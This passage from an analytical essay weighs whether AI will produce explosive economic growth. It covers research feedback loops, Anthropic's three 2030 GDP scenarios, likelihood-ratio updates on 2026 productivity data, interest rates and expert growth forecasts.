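Some of GATE's simplifications favour fast growth. By default, a single planner with perfect foresight makes all investment decisions, so doubts about whether AI will pay off never slow investment. The model also doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive tasks, which leaves out one of the main reasons to expect some tasks to be hard to automate. On the other hand, it omits productivity growth from causes other than AI.

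### Automated research

Taking over a fixed set of tasks raises the level of output once. AI could also raise the growth rate for longer by speeding up research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the equation that economists commonly use for this. If A is the level of technology and E is research effort,

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β.

Here λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. If research effort doubles permanently, technology eventually becomes 2^r times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

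For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for r, so doubling research effort would eventually raise TFP by about 25 percent. If AI did half of all research tasks for free, then by the formula for free tasks, effective research effort would double if s is near zero and quadruple at s = 0.5. TFP would eventually rise by 25 to 56 percent. That gain would be very large, but it would be a level effect spread over many years.

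A lasting increase in growth requires a lasting increase in the growth rate of research effort, because in the long run TFP grows at r times the growth rate of effort. With r at about 0.32, TFP grows about 1.3 percent a year if effort grows 4 percent. If AI made effort grow 25 percent a year, TFP would grow 8 percent.

AI research could create such growth by feeding on itself. When better software makes AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If E grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes

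growth rate of A = A^(λ − β).

Growth then speeds up when r is greater than one (that is, when λ is greater than β) and slows down when r is less than one. For the whole economy, r is 0.32, far below one, but it could be much higher for AI software alone.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that r is probably above one. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares improvements in software with growth in the number of human researchers. This method may overstate r, because researchers also had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. If some of the improvement came from that extra computing power, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would make less progress than this estimate implies.

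Faster software research is one of three feedback loops that Forethought considers in *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*. Forethought gives this loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65 percent for a loop that also improves chip technology and 80 percent for one that produces more chips. These figures are subjective estimates. The loops with better odds are slower, because companies have to design chips and build factories.

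For the whole economy, research doesn't have to sustain the acceleration alone. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can replace human labour, so that output depends only on technology and on capital, which includes the AI workers. If doubling all capital multiplies output by 2^b, growth explodes when

r + b > 1.

With r at 0.32, b only has to exceed 0.68. If the economy could duplicate every factory and the AI systems that staff it, b would be one.

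Land, minerals and energy could push b below the threshold if they accounted for more than about a third of production. Their share is smaller today, but if they are hard to replace, it will grow as everything else becomes abundant. The condition for explosive growth could therefore hold at first and fail later.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loop with this economic one. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

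Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. This is possible because, in the simple growth formula x/(1 − s), a large x can make up for a low s. Their finding seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti's calculation that free software would add only 2 percent to GDP, but that calculation holds all other technology fixed. In Davidson and colleagues' model, better software also speeds up research on other technologies.

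The six-year result still assumes away the most important bottleneck, because AI already does all software research when the simulation begins. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation simple, and it shows what could follow from fully automating that research, not whether or when that will happen. Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic scenario model, in which automated research has only a small effect.

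### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

AI research can speed itself up indefinitely only if AI does nearly all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement that this requires. Greater efficiency lets a given amount of computing power run more AI researchers, much as population growth adds human ones. Greater capability lets AI do research tasks it couldn't do before. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, which is not enough to sustain exponential progress. But adding AI researchers helps less and less if AI doesn't also become more capable, because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research.

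People are still a bottleneck in AI research in 2026, since the models METR tried could not design useful tests for AI. As long as people have to choose the questions and judge the results, AI can do most of the work in a laboratory without multiplying the laboratory's output. If AI did 80 percent of research tasks for free and s were near zero, research would go five times as fast but no faster.

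A fivefold speedup would still be a big change, and there are signs that AI research has already accelerated. The most direct is METR's uncertain estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. But a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating, and a single comparison of two periods can't show that.

Outside AI companies, the evidence resembles the results for software. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites research by Hao and co-authors on scientific papers published between 1980 and 2025. Natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 percent. This doesn't show that AI tripled scientific progress, because the AI users may have been more productive to begin with and the number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries.

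Forecasts of infinite growth at a particular date also have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fit past data well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade as families chose to have fewer children. AI workers could restore the kind of feedback that once accelerated population growth, since an economy can build more of them as it gets richer. But we can't predict from such a curve which scarce input or human decision will interrupt that feedback.

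## How far the data should move the odds

The weak version of the argument, that small effects so far lower the odds of large ones later, is right, but figures up to 2026 lower those odds only modestly, and mostly for forecasts of very fast growth before 2030. The strong version, that small effects so far set an upper limit on later ones, needs all four premises, and at least two of them fail.

### The likelihood ratio

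A likelihood ratio is how probable the observed data are under one hypothesis divided by how probable they are under another. It updates odds by simple multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone gives fast growth odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent. If this year's figures are half as likely if fast growth is coming as they are if slow growth is coming, the ratio is 0.5 and the odds fall to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5 percent. If the figures are equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however disappointing the figures look.

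Calculating the ratio requires knowing how much growth a fast-growth hypothesis implied for the years already observed, which few forecasters of fast growth have stated. Korinek and colleagues are an exception, because their scenario model follows the American economy month by month up to 2030.

### Three paths to 2030

In the model, the economy consists of complementary tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers. The TFP gain approximately follows Acemoglu's formula, with inputs that grow over time. All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026.

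| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which people use it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in those cases | 35% to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% to 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
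| GDP growth over the past year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by only 13 percent, but GDP rises by 32 percent because firms also build up a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The size of that buildup depends on how easily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured well. With other plausible values for this, the GDP gain ranges from 21 to 43 percent.

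The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and advances in robotics. In the model, research raises productivity but doesn't lead to further automation, so it can't produce the self-reinforcing growth that some researchers expect. The model also excludes the extra demand from building data centres, which is part of actual GDP.

Anthropic, which published the model, sells AI and benefits if people believe AI will transform the economy. It also used data from its own product, Claude, to estimate how many tasks AI affects. Acemoglu, Cunningham and other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one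 said the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### What the paths imply for each year

Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, and that the muted effects so far fit both a modest path and the start of an extreme one. They chart yearly growth for the whole period but give figures only for the year to January 2030. The rates for 2026 and 2027 in this table are approximations based on their inputs and formulas.

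| Year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | about 7% |
| 2029 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The growth rates for 2026 and 2027 leave out the output lost while displaced workers look for new jobs. Including it would lower the rates in the extreme scenario somewhat. By the same calculation, about a fifth of the GDP gap between the modest and extreme scenarios appears by the start of 2028, so "almost all" is a slight exaggeration. The extreme scenario would also become visible sooner than that phrase suggests, because 7 percent growth in 2027 would be easy to notice.

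### A worked update

The labour force grows equally fast in all three scenarios, so differences in GDP growth are roughly differences in productivity growth. Yearly productivity growth varies for many reasons unrelated to AI, and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point is a reasonable guess for this noise. Suppose that growth in some year turns out exactly as the modest scenario implies. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio of another scenario to the modest one is

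e^(−d² / (2s²)),

where d is the difference between the two scenarios' growth rates and s is the standard deviation. For the extreme scenario in 2026, d is 1.6 and the ratio is e^(−1.28), or 0.28. For the substantial scenario, d is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.88.

The table applies these ratios to starting probabilities invented for illustration. The last column starts again from the first column and uses only the growth figure for 2029, which statisticians will publish in 2030.

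| Scenario | Starting probability (invented) | After an ordinary 2026 | After an ordinary 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50% | 57% | 99% |
| Substantial | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| Extreme | 10% | 3% | close to 0 |

Ordinary growth in 2026 would hardly change the odds between the modest and substantial scenarios, but if growth were still ordinary in 2029, that would almost settle which of the three scenarios is right.

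The fall from 10 to 3 percent is probably larger than the 2026 figures justify. In the extreme scenario, much of the extra growth in 2026 comes in the last months of the year. Productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter. The likelihood ratio for those twelve months is about 0.6, which would lower the probability from 10 percent to only about 6 percent.

The result also depends on the size of the noise, s. If s were 0.5, the ratio for 2026 would be below 0.01, but the statistics are far less precise than that, since two legitimate measures of productivity growth in 2025 differ by 0.6 points. If s were 1.5, the ratio would be 0.57. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives some support for the larger value. Its economists' combined forecasts for average growth from 2025 to 2029 have a central 80 percent range of 0.7 to 4.6 percent, which corresponds to a standard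 deviation of about 1.5 points. However, that range is wider than ordinary noise alone would make it, because it includes their uncertainty about AI.

The calculation covers only three dated paths, but a boom could also begin after 2030. Suppose half of the 10 percent for extreme growth belongs to a path on which growth stays ordinary until the 2030s. An ordinary 2026 is as probable on that path as on the modest one, so the later path's ratio is 1. The total probability of extreme growth then falls from 10 percent to 7 percent instead of 3, and most of the 7 percent belongs to the later boom, because years of ordinary growth count mainly against an early one.

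### The sceptic's best case

A sceptic can object that these scenarios make the test too easy. Korinek and colleagues published them in September 2026 and chose inputs that fit how little firms were using AI by then, so none of the scenarios could have failed already. A fairer test would use forecasts made before the data came in.

Some of those forecasts have failed, at least if the gains were supposed to start soon. In 2023 McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add up to 3.4 percentage points a year to growth in advanced economies. American productivity data make it very unlikely that AI already adds even 2 points. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists also looks mistaken. But Goldman Sachs forecast a productivity boom only once half of businesses had adopted AI, which hasn't happened, so its forecast remains untested.

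The sceptic's more important point is that output seems to respond only weakly to improvements in AI's abilities. The length of software tasks that AI can do has grown more than 250-fold since GPT-4, or about eight doublings. Furman credits AI with adding perhaps half a percent to productivity in total, which works out to about 0.06 percent per doubling. At that rate, if AI's abilities kept improving at the recent pace of three doublings a year, AI would add only 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Merali's experiment also suggests a weak response, since task times fell by only about 8 percent for each year of progress in the models.

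AI improved enormously, but output barely moved. This is better evidence against large growth effects later than low growth alone, because if AI had hardly improved, small effects would show little about what better AI could do.

Each further quiet year should also count for more than the last, because it rules out a larger share of the years in which a boom could still start. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to a boom starting between 2027 and 2046, with every year equally likely, and a 50 percent chance to no boom at all. The chance of a boom falls to 48.7 percent after one quiet year, 33 percent after ten, and 20 percent after fifteen. The first quiet year lowers it by 1.3 percentage points and the sixteenth by 3.3.

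### How much of the case survives

Delay explains part of the small measured effect. By the estimates in the scenario model, people used AI for only 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026 (10 percent of 14 percent). Even a very useful tool adds little to output at that level of use. Systems that can do hours of work on their own are also recent. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so firms have had little more than a year to reorganise around anything like it, and a J-curve could hide some of the early gains.

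The sceptic can reply that low use is itself evidence, because chatbots are cheap and firms would use them more if they were worth much more. This is a fair point about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it applies less to newer systems, which most firms have hardly tried.

The other answer is that output need not rise by the same amount with every doubling. AI may progress from four-minute tasks to four-hour tasks and still leave most jobs with steps that only people can do. Removing the last of those steps can multiply output, so a constant 0.06 percent per doubling is a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do nearly all work. But nobody has observed an economy with such AI, so this answer shows only that a boom is possible.

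Output has responded weakly to better AI within a year or two of each improvement, so forecasts in which very capable AI arrives and growth reaches 15 or 30 percent almost immediately deserve lower odds than they did in 2023. The data so far are almost as probable under a slower transformation, which might raise growth by a few percentage points in the 2030s, as under modest change. The likelihood ratio between these two is therefore close to 1, and an observer's odds should depend mostly on what they believe about future AI and about bottlenecks.

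### Signs that could come sooner

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity where firms use it. The article adds that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals. Some other measures should show which path the economy is on before GDP does.

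In the scenario model, spending on the tasks AI has taken over grows by about 40 percent a year on the modest path and more than doubles every year on the extreme one, reaching about 1 percent and 12 percent of GDP by 2030. This spending covers all the computers and software that do the work, so the revenue of AI developers would be only part of it. Carollo and colleagues found that these developers now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. The whole industry is only about 2 percent of GDP. AI developers' current revenue fits either path, so its growth over the next two years will be more informative than its present level.

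Revenue can overstate or understate AI's benefits. It rises when start-ups spend their investors' money on AI, when AI companies buy from one another, or when firms pay for experiments they later abandon. But competition could also push prices down so far that revenue grows slowly while users gain a lot. A company that pays $1 million for AI presumably expects at least that much benefit, but its output shows whether it was right.

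**Work done by AI.** The share of the economy's work for which people use AI rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 2.2 percent by the start of 2028 on the modest path, and to 7.4 percent on the extreme path. Surveys could detect a difference that large, although the 1.4 percent is a rough estimate. Late in 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues had to guess how often those firms used it for a given task.

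A related measure is the share of AI use in which people hand over a task completely. In Anthropic's usage data, the share is about half for its chatbot and three quarters for companies that build Claude into their own software. These figures cover only the small part of all work that involves AI. Users who delegate a task may also check the result carefully or throw it away. In the model, to a first approximation, the TFP gain is the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them, so a higher share is a better sign of disruption than of productivity.

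METR tentatively estimates that research progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This could reflect a self-sustaining feedback loop or a useful tool that will soon reach its limits. Further acceleration in later measurements would make the feedback loop more likely. Even if the acceleration at one AI company is real, it could take years to affect other industries.

**Real interest rates.** Interest rates after inflation depend partly on what people expect decades ahead, so they could react before any boom begins. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2024 that rates should rise if markets expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and those who fear that AI will kill them have less reason too. In the standard model,

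real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption,

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, expected growth of 15 percent instead of 2 would raise the rate by 13 percentage points. As of late 2025, no such rise had occurred.

This is strong evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but only weak evidence against a boom itself. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance of ten years of such growth within the next thirty. Expected growth over the thirty years then rises by only 0.1 × 13 × 10/30, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, and thirty-year rates rise by about as much. Government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move rates by that amount. Investors may also be wrong about AI.

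The link is even weaker if most people don't expect to share in the growth. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. The scenario model doesn't connect growth with saving the way Chow and colleagues do. Its return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent in the extreme scenario, and Korinek and colleagues say that adding the connection could raise the return substantially.

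### What experts expect if AI progress is rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on how much growth they would expect if they knew that AI was about to become extremely capable. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It can outperform all freelance software engineers, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance.

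| Group | Growth 2025–2029, all things considered | Growth 2025–2029 if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters with a strong record | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

These are median forecasts of average yearly growth. Even with such AI, the typical economist expects less than a quarter of the growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which has no capable robots. The economists are not very sure of this, and their typical 80 percent range for 2045 to 2049 under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 percent a year.

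If the economists are right, ordinary GDP growth up to 2030 will be weak evidence about how capable AI has become. They estimate that rapid progress would raise average growth over the five years by only 0.8 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the business cycle. Their differing views about AI's abilities also account for little of the variance in their forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that gives the share as 5.2 percent, and the share is even smaller for growth in 2030.

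Treating these forecasts as separate evidence for small effects, on top of the productivity data, would partly count the same facts twice. The economists already knew that measured effects were small, and many reasoned from the slow spread of earlier technologies. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 3 percent of the experts the institute contacted completed the survey.

The forecasts will be more useful once the institute can compare them with results. If AI comes close to the rapid scenario by 2030 and growth stays near 3 percent, the sceptics will have much stronger evidence that output responds weakly to AI's abilities. If AI progresses slowly, the same growth would leave that question open.
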